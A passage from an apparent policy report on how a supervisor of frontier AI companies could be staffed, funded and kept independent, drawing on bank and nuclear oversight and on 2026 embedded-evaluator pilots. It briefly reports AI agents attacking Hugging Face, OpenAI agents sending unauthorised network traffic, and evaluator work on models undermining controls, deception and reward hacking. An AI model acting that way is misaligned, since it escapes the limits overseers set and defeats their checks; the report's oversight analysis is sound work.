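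A supervisor also needs enough people for in-depth examinations. Hsu says a bank examination can occupy up to a dozen people for six to twelve weeks, which for a dozen people is 72 to 144 weeks of one person's work. If 18 people supervised an AI company, each working 44 weeks a year and spending 40% of that time on work other than routine monitoring, as in New York, they would have about 317 weeks of work available. That is enough for two to four such examinations a year. If the company produced a new model every three months, the team could examine each one only if the examinations were near the short end of that range, and it would have too little time left to examine the company's security.

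Contractors could help with rare skills, such as attacking a model's safeguards. But supervisors can rely too much on outside reports, as they did at the Co-operative Bank, and a supervisor who cannot judge a contractor's work has no reason to trust it. The supervisor's own staff should therefore choose the questions, watch some of the tests and decide what the results mean.

### Pay and recruitment

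The general US federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000 a year, and experienced AI researchers can earn several times as much at a frontier company. Congress has made exceptions for other regulators that compete with industry for staff. American bank regulators set their own pay, and the NRC has a special salary scale for its resident inspectors. An AI supervisor would almost certainly need a similar exemption for its technical staff. The exemption would be less necessary for interviewers, lawyers and managers, who could come from other regulators at ordinary regulatory salaries.

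Many bank supervisors have recently left their jobs. Staff at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, fell from more than 6,300 at the end of 2024 to just over 5,000 a year later, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*. The Federal Reserve plans to cut its Washington supervision division by 30%, from 500 people to about 350, by the end of 2026, the trade publication Banking Dive reported. Some of those who leave know how to question executives and follow up a finding, and they could teach AI researchers those skills while learning the technology from them.

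The cuts also show how quickly a supervisor can lose experience. In 2025 the FDIC's inspector general warned that the agency might have too few examiners left to finish that year's compulsory examinations, according to Banking Dive. In a 2026 survey reported in Alix's *Banks start fresh amid regulatory turnover*, 35% of bank leaders thought their latest examiner was inexperienced compared with previous years, as did 42% of those at banks that the FDIC mainly supervises. Banks may have their own reasons to criticise examiners, but their answers are consistent with the loss of staff.

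Replacing that experience takes much longer than losing it. Michael Barr, the former Federal Reserve vice chair for supervision, says it took nearly a decade to build up the Fed's capacity (Free Malaysia Today, *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount*, 2025). After the thrift regulator moved to Dallas, the share of trainees among its examiners was about twice the national average. Even if it paid well, an agency supervising frontier AI would start with nearly everyone new to the job.

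### An estimate for six companies

A rough estimate for two designs can show whether money or recruitment is the bigger obstacle. One design gives each AI company a supervisory team like the one assigned to a large bank, and the other gives each company two or three resident inspectors, like a nuclear plant. Both need some specialists who work across companies.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
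| Companies | 6 | The top of the usual range for the United States |
| Dedicated team per company | 15 to 20 | Slightly below the New York Fed's average of 21 |
| Residents per company, in the other design | 2 to 3 | NRC practice |
| Shared specialists | 30 to 40 | A guess: one for every three people on the dedicated teams |
| Management and support | 26% on top | The New York Fed's ratio, which includes some trainees |
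| Average salary | $200,000 or $500,000 | Roughly the federal ceiling, and a guess at what would attract experts |
| Other costs per person | $300,000 | Chosen to match the FDIC's budget at the lower salary |

The last figure is the FDIC's 2026 budget of $2.49 billion (Reg Report, *DOGE cuts to FDIC workforce live on in ’26 operating budget*, 2025) divided by just over 5,000 employees, or about $500,000 each. It is only a rough guide, because the FDIC also closes failed banks and has different equipment needs. An AI supervisor might spend much more on computing if it ran large tests itself.

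| | Dedicated teams | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Staff assigned to companies | 90 to 120 | 12 to 18 |
| Shared specialists | 30 to 40 | 30 to 40 |
| Management and support | 31 to 42 | 11 to 15 |
| Total staff | 151 to 202 | 53 to 73 |
| Yearly cost at the lower salary | $76 million to $101 million | $26 million to $37 million |
| Yearly cost at the higher salary | $121 million to $161 million | $42 million to $58 million |
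| Equal fee per company, lower salary | $13 million to $17 million | $4 million to $6 million |
| Equal fee per company, higher salary | $20 million to $27 million | $7 million to $10 million |

We can see which assumption matters most by starting with a middle case (18 people per company, 36 shared specialists and the lower salary) and changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Total staff | Yearly cost |
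|---|---|---|
| None | 181 | $91 million |
| 3 residents per company instead of 18 people | 68 | $34 million |
| 39 people per company | 340 | $170 million |
| Higher salary | 181 | $145 million |
| 3 companies instead of 6 | 113 | $57 million |
| Twice as many shared specialists | 227 | $113 million |
| Half as much management and support | 163 | $81 million |

The result depends most on the number of supervisors at each company. The figure of 39 combines the New York Fed's largest team with its largest group of risk specialists, so it is an upper limit on what the Fed did in 2014. Resident inspectors would cost far less, but each AI company would then have about as many dedicated supervisors as the FAA had technical staff for each Boeing model, and the FAA missed what MCAS could do.

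Finding about 180 suitable people would be much harder than paying them. Paying everyone the higher salary adds $54 million a year in the middle case. Paying it only to technical staff would reduce the extra cost to about $27 million in total if they made up half of the 181 people. The most expensive version in the main estimate costs $27 million per company, which is less than 3% of the $1 billion in yearly research spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest as a threshold for regulation.

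### Dividing the bill

Taxpayers could fund the supervisor, or AI companies could pay fees, as British banks and American nuclear plants do. Fees seem fairer, since the companies create the need for supervision, and they mean the supervisor doesn't have to compete for tax money every year. But fees don't fully protect a supervisor from political pressure to make cuts. The FDIC is funded by banks' insurance premiums, and it still cut about a fifth of its staff in line with White House demands.

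Equal fees would be hardest on the smallest company. Suppose six companies spend $1 billion, $3 billion, $6 billion, $10 billion, $10 billion and $20 billion a year on research, and the supervisor costs $91 million. If each pays in proportion to its spending, the smallest pays about $2 million and the largest $36 million. But the largest then provides 40% of the supervisor's income, which the supervisor would have to replace if that company moved abroad. Dividing part of the cost equally and the rest by spending would charge the smallest company less than equal fees would, and make the supervisor less dependent on the largest than proportional fees would.

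Charging companies by the hour would be a mistake. The thrift regulator's fees partly reimbursed the cost of examinations, so they dropped when examinations did. A supervisor that lost staff would do fewer examinations and have less money to hire replacements. Companies would also have a reason to object to every extra question, because it would add to their bill. A fixed yearly fee avoids both problems, as long as the supervisor can ask for more in an emergency.

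### How much AI tools could save

The New York Fed's teams receive more reports than they can read closely, so they mostly look for changes since the previous report. AI tools could read every report, compare it with earlier ones and pick out contradictions for a person to investigate. Hsu would leave checklists and documentation requirements to automated monitoring, and save full examinations for the largest risks.

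Nobody has measured how many supervisors such tools could replace. If they halved the time spent on routine work, which takes 60% of a team's hours, each team could shrink by 30%. In the middle case, that would save about 41 posts, including support staff, or $20 million a year. That estimate is probably too high, because routine work includes meetings and other tasks that software cannot do. The agency could instead keep all its staff and use the saved time for examinations, which would allow four to eight a year at each company instead of two to four. That would be a better use of the time, because the team of 18 runs short on examinations.

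AI companies also produce far more material for supervisors to review than banks do. A company running thousands of agents may generate more logs in a day than a team could read in a year. The team would then need tools to review the logs at all, so the tools would not reduce the number of supervisors needed.

The most capable AI tools for supervisors may come from the companies they supervise. A company that hosted the supervisor's model could see which documents officials were reading and guess what they would ask next. It could also change the model without warning or withdraw it during a dispute. Even if the company intended no harm, the supervisor could miss something because its model shared a weakness with the one it was checking. For instance, both models might have learned from the same training data to overlook a certain kind of deception.

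Using a rival's model would reduce these risks, but it could expose one company's secrets to another unless the supervisor ran the model on its own computers. A model with downloadable weights would be easier to run there, though it might be less capable. The supervisor could test either model by planting known problems in a set of logs. If the model found 45 of 50, officials would know that it missed about a tenth of that kind of problem. The test wouldn't cover kinds of problem that officials hadn't thought to plant, so people would still need to read a random sample of the logs.

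## Keeping supervisors independent of companies and politicians

A supervisor that used a company's own AI model to check that company would depend on the firm it was meant to judge. Job offers, long acquaintance and political pressure can also weaken a supervisor's independence, and a safeguard against one of these often doesn't protect against the others.

### Four kinds of independence

| Independence from | What threatens it | Usual protection |
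|---|---|---|
| The firm's money | Shares, gifts, hopes of a job | Bans on shareholdings, a waiting period before joining the firm |
| The firm's outlook | Years spent among its staff | Moving supervisors between firms, comparing firms |
| Ministers or presidents | Dismissal, budget cuts, vetoes | Fixed terms, limits on removal, separate funding |
| Control over what it publishes | Secrecy rules, someone else's right to edit | A legal duty to publish |

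An agency can be independent of politicians but not of the companies it supervises, or the reverse. The Federal Reserve earns its own income and does not need Congress to approve its budget, yet in 2009 some of the New York Fed's staff thought their colleagues deferred to the banks. The NRC has barred its inspectors from owning shares in the companies they regulate and publishes inspection results every quarter, but the president can now dismiss its commissioners. The members of Boeing's unit were not independent of the company, since Boeing paid them and its managers pressed them for approvals.

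### Two supervisors for the same bank

Some of the best evidence on lenient supervision comes from banks that two agencies took turns examining. Under a 1994 law, federal and state examiners alternated at state-chartered American banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Both applied the same rules and rated each bank from 1 (best) to 5. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared their ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Because the law fixed the timetable, a bank could not choose its examiner, and federal examiners were no more likely than state ones to arrive when a bank was in trouble.

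| Who took turns | Downgrades: federal | Downgrades: state | Upgrades: federal | Upgrades: state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and state | 73% | 27% | 35% | 65% |
| FDIC and state | 60% | 40% | 46% | 54% |
| All banks in the study | 62% | 38% | 45% | 55% |

The gap was widest in the grade for a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgment. New lending did not slow after a federal examination, but banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less, which suggests that federal examiners made them face problems sooner.

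State leniency was associated with worse results later. A bank was 40% more likely to end up in severe distress if the gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) wider. Agarwal and colleagues allowed for the possibility that complicated banks both fail more often and divide examiners more, but they still do not claim to have proved that leniency caused the distress.

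They also tested explanations for why state regulators were softer. Local unemployment explained the most, apparently because state officials did not want to endanger jobs and lending in a weak economy. State agencies that were short of money and skilled staff were also more lenient. The study found no support for corruption as an explanation, including regulators going easy on a bank in the hope of working there.

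The state regulators' association, CSBS (2018), disputed the findings. It replied that examiners from both sides take part in many examinations, particularly when they expect a downgrade, so a rating from a joint examination does not belong to one agency. The study would understate the gap between the agencies if the records mixed them up at random, but overstate it if federal staff tended to take the lead when a downgrade was coming.

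A national government may have the same incentives towards its AI companies as a state has towards its banks. It wants the jobs and tax revenue, and it worries about losing ground to foreign rivals. An AI supervisor could therefore become lenient even if no company offers its staff jobs.

### Job offers and deference

Critics of the "revolving door", the movement of staff between regulators and firms, usually assume that supervisors go easy on possible future employers. But a firm may want to hire an examiner who knows the rules thoroughly, which would give ambitious examiners a reason to be strict. The bank study is consistent with this second possibility but cannot settle the question, because it compared state examiners with federal ones and would miss a temptation that affected both equally. Findings from banking also may not carry over to AI, where the pay gap between regulators and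 firms is very wide.

Agencies do not always collect the information they need to detect biased examinations. In 2020 GAO found that the FDIC had no process for asking departing examiners where they were going to work, according to Regulatory Report's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020). The FDIC therefore could not reliably tell whose recent examinations to check for bias.

Supervisors can come to share the outlook of the companies they oversee, which is harder to detect than a job offer. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review what the bank should learn from the financial crisis (Beim 2014, testimony to the Senate). Beim reported that a number of staff thought supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and had been less forceful as a result. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job,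 I saw the capture set in." Senior officers asked Beim to remove that remark from the report, but he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

These were opinions, and Beim had no comparison group of supervisors. But the remark about three weeks is informative even as one person's impression, because that is too little time to become close friends with a bank's managers or negotiate a job with them. New supervisors more likely learned deference from their own colleagues, in which case moving them to another bank after five years would not have helped.

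The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has examined agencies' defences against capture instead of trying to measure capture itself. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) reviewed the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest American banks, and made nine recommendations. The OCC already moved the lead examiner at each large bank every five years and had separate staff review findings before sending them to the bank. But examiners did not have to record important conversations with bankers, according to GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019), and the agency had a policy of deleting drafts.

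Suppose an examiner's draft called a bank's lending controls "deficient" and the final letter called them "in need of improvement". Keeping the draft and a note of the meeting in between would let a reviewer see that the wording had changed and ask why. At RBS, the earlier draft of the letter survived, so investigators could tell that supervisors had accepted a weaker warning.

Regulatory Report's *Over objections by bank regulator, GAO makes nine recommendations* (2019) noted that the OCC objected to GAO's recommendations. After a similar GAO review in 2017, the Federal Reserve said it was already managing the risk effectively. Neither review established that a particular bank had received favours, and poor records would have made that hard to prove.

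### What the safeguards cost

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills lists eight safeguards against capture. Regulators have adopted several of them because they sound sensible, though there is little evidence that they work.

| Wills's proposal | Evidence from banks and nuclear plants |
|---|---|
| Move supervisors to another firm at least every five years | The NRC found no data to support its own limit |
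| Do on-site work elsewhere | No direct test, but banks took more risk when supervisors were further away |
| Make supervisors wait several years before joining a firm they supervised | Indirect: job hopes did not explain state regulators' leniency |
| Examine one question across several firms | Common practice, with no measured effect on leniency |
| Have several agencies supervise the same firm | The best tested, with mixed results |
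| Have another organisation review the supervisors | Reviews have found weak records, but nobody has measured their effect on leniency |
| Hire people who think differently | No measured effect |
| Appoint a devil's advocate | No measured effect |

**Overlapping agencies.** State and federal examiners inspected state-chartered banks together before the alternating timetable began. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar nationally chartered ones before and after the change. Once the agencies took turns, the state-chartered banks received better ratings and held slightly less capital, although their expenses also fell. Overlap therefore seems to work best when the stricter agency is always present, but this duplicates work for the firm.

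Overlap can also cause delay. A congressional investigation largely blamed inconsistent oversight by two agencies for the 2008 failure of Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history. Letting a firm choose between agencies is worse. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a different federal regulator after its existing regulators questioned its property valuations and riskier loans. An AI company should not be able to leave a strict supervisor for another one.

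The OCC planned to move its examiners out of large banks' offices to reduce capture, but its head, Joseph Otting, dropped the plan as impractical, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*. Supervisors who work off-site see less of what happens at the firm each day, and they could still absorb its outlook in video calls or from each other.

In a horizontal review, several teams would examine how each AI company monitors its own agents, so an unusually lenient team should stand out. These reviews would take time that the teams could have spent examining their own companies in depth. With only six companies to compare, a supervisor also could not tell whether all its teams were missing the same problems.

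**Cooling-off periods.** Suppose a specialist earns $200,000 at the agency and could earn $800,000 at an AI company. A two-year ban on joining AI companies, spent in another job at $200,000, would cost that person $1.2 million. Over five years at the agency, that is $240,000 a year, more than the salary, and many good candidates would refuse the job. The agency could instead pay people during the ban. If ten specialists left for AI companies each year, paying each $200,000 a year for two years would cost $4 million a year, or about 4% of the $91 million budget in the earlier estimate. Reviewing a leaver's recent work, as GAO wanted the FDIC to do, would be much cheaper, but it could only find favours after they had been done.

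Bans on shareholdings cost the public little, but they would keep out some recruits who come from AI companies, because these people often hold shares that they cannot easily sell. The agency could give them a deadline to sell and keep them from supervising their former employer until they do. It would also have to enforce the ban. GAO found that the OCC had no policy of checking its data on conflicts of interest when it chose an examination team.

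Outside reviewers need access to company secrets and take up supervisors' time. Their reports also tend to arrive late, as Zelmer's did on the Co-operative Bank. An AI supervisor could have outsiders review a random sample of its decisions each year, including decisions to take no action, so that reviews don't happen only after a disaster.

NRC staff who disagree with a safety decision can file a "differing professional opinion", which forces the agency to review their concern. In *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, Stein calls the process inefficient but useful. It can delay decisions, and a dissenter's career may suffer. A dissent is also less useful to the public if it stays secret, as the regional official's objection to the NRC's 2026 inspection changes has. An AI supervisor would need to answer such objections within days if a company was about to release a model.

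### Fresh eyes or experience

Rotation removes the knowledge that makes supervision by judgment useful. Suppose supervisors need 18 months to get to know an AI company, about as long as NRC residents needed at a plant. Suppose also that the team has 18 people and everyone stays as long as the rules allow.

| Longest posting | Share of it spent learning | New arrivals each year | Team members still learning |
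|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 50% | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 years | 30% | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 7 years | 21% | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 years | 15% | 1.8 | 2.7 |

On these assumptions, a three-year limit would leave half the team still learning at any time. A ten-year limit would reduce that to fewer than three people, but some of the others would have known the company's managers for most of a decade. Many would leave before reaching either limit, as resident inspectors have, so the number still learning would be higher in practice.

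The case for long postings is weaker in one respect for AI than for nuclear plants, because a supervisor's technical knowledge of a model may be out of date within a year. But their knowledge of the people lasts, including which manager plays down bad results and whose warnings have proved right. Supervisors moved between AI companies would also arrive knowing a direct rival's secrets, which is not a problem when they move between power plants.

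A supervisory agency could rotate the head of each team every five years, since that person decides how hard to press the company, and let the specialists stay longer. The OCC already moves its lead examiners on this schedule. People from other teams could also join an examination for a few weeks, as NRC resident inspectors did at other plants. But if deference comes from the agency's own culture, only different managers will change it.

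### Protection from presidents

Legislatures usually protect a regulator from politicians with fixed terms, limits on removal and separate funding. The NRC had at least part of each. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. One term ends each June, so a president who took office in January and waited for terms to expire would fill three of the five seats in about two and a half years.

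The law allowed the president to remove commissioners before their fixed term ended only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Without that limit, a fixed term only sets the date by which a commissioner must leave.

Plant owners' fees cover most of the NRC's costs, but the White House budget office still has to approve its budget. Separate income also gives a regulator little protection from a president who can dismiss the people who decide how to spend it, and it did not prevent the recent staff cuts at the FDIC.

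In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) whose term ran until 2029. Hanson was the first commissioner a president had fired since the NRC began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Hanson did not challenge the dismissal in court.

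Another commissioner resigned in August, leaving three, the minimum the NRC needs to make decisions. Two new commissioners joined in December (Morgan Lewis, *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026 Poised*, 2026). *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Trump had also replaced the chair, and the White House was reviewing all the agency's draft rules.

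It is hard to tell whether the dismissal has changed any safety decision. The commissioners approved the 2026 cuts to inspections, but the NRC's own staff had proposed them. A commissioner who voted differently for fear of dismissal would be unlikely to admit it.

#### The 2026 ruling

A year after Hanson was dismissed, the U.S. Supreme Court removed most of the doubt about whether the dismissal was legal. Trump had also fired Rebecca Slaughter, saying her service did not fit the administration's priorities. She was a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, had upheld the commission's protection from such dismissals. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices overruled that precedent. They held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to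 remove at will anyone who exercises it.

The ruling directly concerned only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* describes similar protections at dozens of other agencies as being on "precarious legal footing". The NRC's commissioners have almost certainly lost their protection too, because the agency issues licences, makes rules and fines companies, which are plainly executive powers.

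The Federal Reserve may be an exception, because the Court sees it as following in the tradition of the early national banks, which presidents did not fully control. On the same day, the Court sided with Lisa Cook, a Fed governor Trump had tried to remove. That ruling is provisional, and the case has gone back to the lower courts (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A new AI agency could hardly claim a similar history.

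The ruling leaves open how far down an agency the president's power reaches. Most civil servants have legal protection from dismissal, but Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, pointed out that presidents can weaken it by classifying more jobs as policy-making. The administration reclassified tens of thousands of posts this way in 2026. A lawyer quoted in WHYY's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government’s regulatory structure* thinks the president can dismiss even apolitical experts. If that view prevailed, a president could remove inspectors who raise concerns as well as commissioners who act on them.

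### The case for elected control

Unelected supervisors can delay a product worth billions of dollars based on their own judgment. The majority in *Slaughter* argued that when officials use such power badly, voters need to know whom to blame "and whom to fire". It added that an agency independent of the president is still subject to politics because it becomes more dependent on Congress.

Stein makes a more practical version of this argument. The NRC was never fully independent, since presidents choose its members and Congress can overturn its policies. Protecting commissioners from removal can also protect those who perform poorly. After a 2019 law required the NRC to modernise, its commissioners took an average of 270 days to vote on staff proposals, although their own procedures allowed at most 60. In 2011 four commissioners complained to the White House that the chairman, Gregory Jaczko,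 was intimidating staff, but he stayed for another seven months.

These examples support the case for accountability, but they do not show that presidents needed the power to fire commissioners at will. The law already allowed presidents to remove commissioners for inefficiency or neglect of duty, and presidents of both parties chose not to use those grounds.

A former chairman of the federal energy regulator warns in the Yale Journal on Regulation that dismissal at will could leave some agencies without enough members to act, because each new president may now remove the other party's commissioners. This does not necessarily help companies either. The American Nuclear Society, whose members work in the field, said that removing commissioners arbitrarily could delay new reactors by making regulation less certain (E&E News, *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency’s leadership*). Gorsuch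 worried that a business out of favour with the White House could face several agencies at once. The White House could easily use an AI supervisor with wide discretion against a company in this way.

Elected officials can control policy without deciding individual cases, by setting the agency's goals, how much risk the public should bear and how much to spend on reducing it. They know much less than an inspector about whether a particular pump works or whether a company has explained its agents' strange behaviour. If a minister or president intervenes in a case, the law could require the instruction to be in writing and the supervisor to publish it, after a delay if it contained secrets. Voters would then know whom to blame, as the Court wanted.

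### What an American AI supervisor could rely on

The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) argues that accidents are now more likely unless other institutions do more to prevent them. It does not estimate how much more likely, but it identifies what still restrains the NRC. The law requires the agency to have reasonable assurance that the public is adequately protected, and courts can overturn a licence if the agency ignored this duty in granting it. Plant owners have to carry insurance, so insurers can charge a careless owner more. Congress can also hold hearings.

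Most of these restraints would be weaker for AI. No law yet gives an American AI supervisor a duty that a court could enforce, and insurers have decades of experience with reactors but hardly any with frontier models. Courts are also better at reviewing a decision than at noticing that an official failed to make one. If a supervisor under political pressure never asked about an AI company's logs, there would be no decision to challenge.

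*Slaughter* does leave room for one kind of independent body. The Court said Congress may create agencies to help with its own work, and it distinguished the power to investigate and inform from the power to enforce the law. Congress might therefore place AI investigators in a body that answers to Congress, as GAO does, and have an agency under the president issue orders to companies. The investigators could publish a warning that the president wanted to suppress, but they could not make a company act on it. Nobody has tested whether such a body could demand information from companies as routinely as a bank supervisor does.

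## How the present oversight of AI companies measures up

No American body can yet demand information from AI companies as routinely as a bank supervisor does from banks. But since October 2026, a few outsiders have worked inside these companies by invitation, and six companies have promised the White House to hire auditors. Five questions help show how close these arrangements come to supervision: who grants access and can withdraw it, who chooses and pays the overseer, what the overseer may publish, who can order a change, and how many people do the work.

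### Amodei's proposal and the banking precedent

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on frontier AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worries that AI has begun to speed up the development of better AI, and that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He argues that companies could keep training models but should take long enough to make them safe, and that outsiders should confirm that they have.

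The outsiders would be embedded evaluators, people from another organisation who work inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this immediately, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other AI companies.

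The case for working inside the company is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release, too late to catch something like the Hugging Face incident. The danger also depends on things that no test of a model covers, such as whether the company monitors all its agents and how it responds to an alarm.

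Amodei cites banking as a precedent because bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison is fair on access, but Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert and dean at the University of Wyoming, told CNBC that supervisors can also give a bank orders and, in extreme cases, close it. Embedded evaluators can only investigate and report. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CNBC article, Hill thinks evaluators that a company picks and can ignore look much like an internal compliance department.

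Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, agrees that evaluators have no veto, but argues that they can find risks the developer missed and make it decide knowingly. Such findings have some value. An outsider with an employee's access to Boeing might have found the test pilot's alarming simulator result on MCAS and told the FAA, which could have refused to certify the aircraft. However, an evaluator at an American AI company has no equivalent regulator to tell.

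Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A leader's motives deserve suspicion, but whether the evaluators would be useful depends on the terms they work under.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work. Anthropic gives the team's six members equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own reports, and Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio,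 get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. METR has said it takes no money from frontier AI companies, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. It relies on donations and grants, and it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

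SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot be a meaningful check on the company, partly because of doubts about its independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

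Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would be expensive to buy. About $10 million of its recent funding came from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. That programme got its money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof.

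The funding is the weaker part of this criticism. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it is about a seventh of the total, and METR could probably manage without it. Evaluators also have to run models to test them, and a government supervisor would be entitled to use them for free.

The social ties are a more serious concern. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. Nuclear inspectors also come from the industry they inspect, but the NRC discourages resident inspectors from socializing with plant employees, and a large agency can avoid assigning recruits to inspect their former employers. METR has about 35 employees, so it has little room to make such assignments.

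Gyges thinks METR is also much too small to keep track of a company with thousands of employees. Six people is a third of the 18 per company in the earlier staffing estimate, which also included shared specialists. Six is still two or three times as many as the NRC keeps at a typical nuclear plant.

Finally, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR has some protection because expelling it after a harsh report would be embarrassing, particularly after Amodei's public promise. It has less protection against quieter pressure, such as broader redactions or a smaller team next year. Gyges accuses Amodei of trying to sabotage real oversight, but Amodei's call in November for a law on embedded evaluators makes that charge less plausible.

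### What METR could publish

METR's first large report under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), supports both sides. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

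Anthropic's August report shows why readers might want to see what a public version leaves out. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed more doubt. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

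METR was evidently willing to correct Anthropic, its host, in public. But the correction concerned how Anthropic described a number, so it does not show whether METR could change a decision to train or release a model.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also respectable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race worse. Bank supervisors keep most of their evidence secret too, but secrecy does less damage in banking because the officials who read the evidence can act on it. METR can only try to persuade outsiders, and it can't show them most of its best evidence.

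### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei by promising outside researchers "employee level" access as well. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes this pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

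Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at what behavior training rewards, what behavior tests can provoke and what happens when OpenAI uses the models internally. They will also study whether a monitor could detect a plan to undermine controls in a model's written reasoning. Transluce has six weeks on site and, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, will check how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

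These are good questions, and answering a narrow question is easier than monitoring a whole company. But problems may arise outside the agreed scope. When OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May 2026, nobody knew which question it fell under.

The visits are also short. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants told GAO that they needed one to two years to get to know a plant. Six people working for four months put in as much time as two full-time supervisors do in a year, but the team will leave just as it begins to learn whom to ask.

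OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. Its protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This last right is valuable because readers could otherwise mistake a clean report on one subject for approval of the whole company.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and questions, and credits OpenAI for running the pilot voluntarily. But the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI did not mention the pledge in its announcement, and presented the agreements as a way of keeping its promises under the White House accord, which is a weaker commitment.

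### The White House accord

President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent committee of the board oversee the results. The accord had no dates until December, when the president's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

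| What each company promised | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| A staff team that watches over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A public timetable for introducing technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for these controls | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | January 2027 |

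The controls should ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This addresses the right danger, given what OpenAI's agents did. But the commitments are voluntary, companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, and the auditors have no set date to finish. The deadline for hiring auditors is also a month before the deadline for having the standards that the auditors would presumably check.

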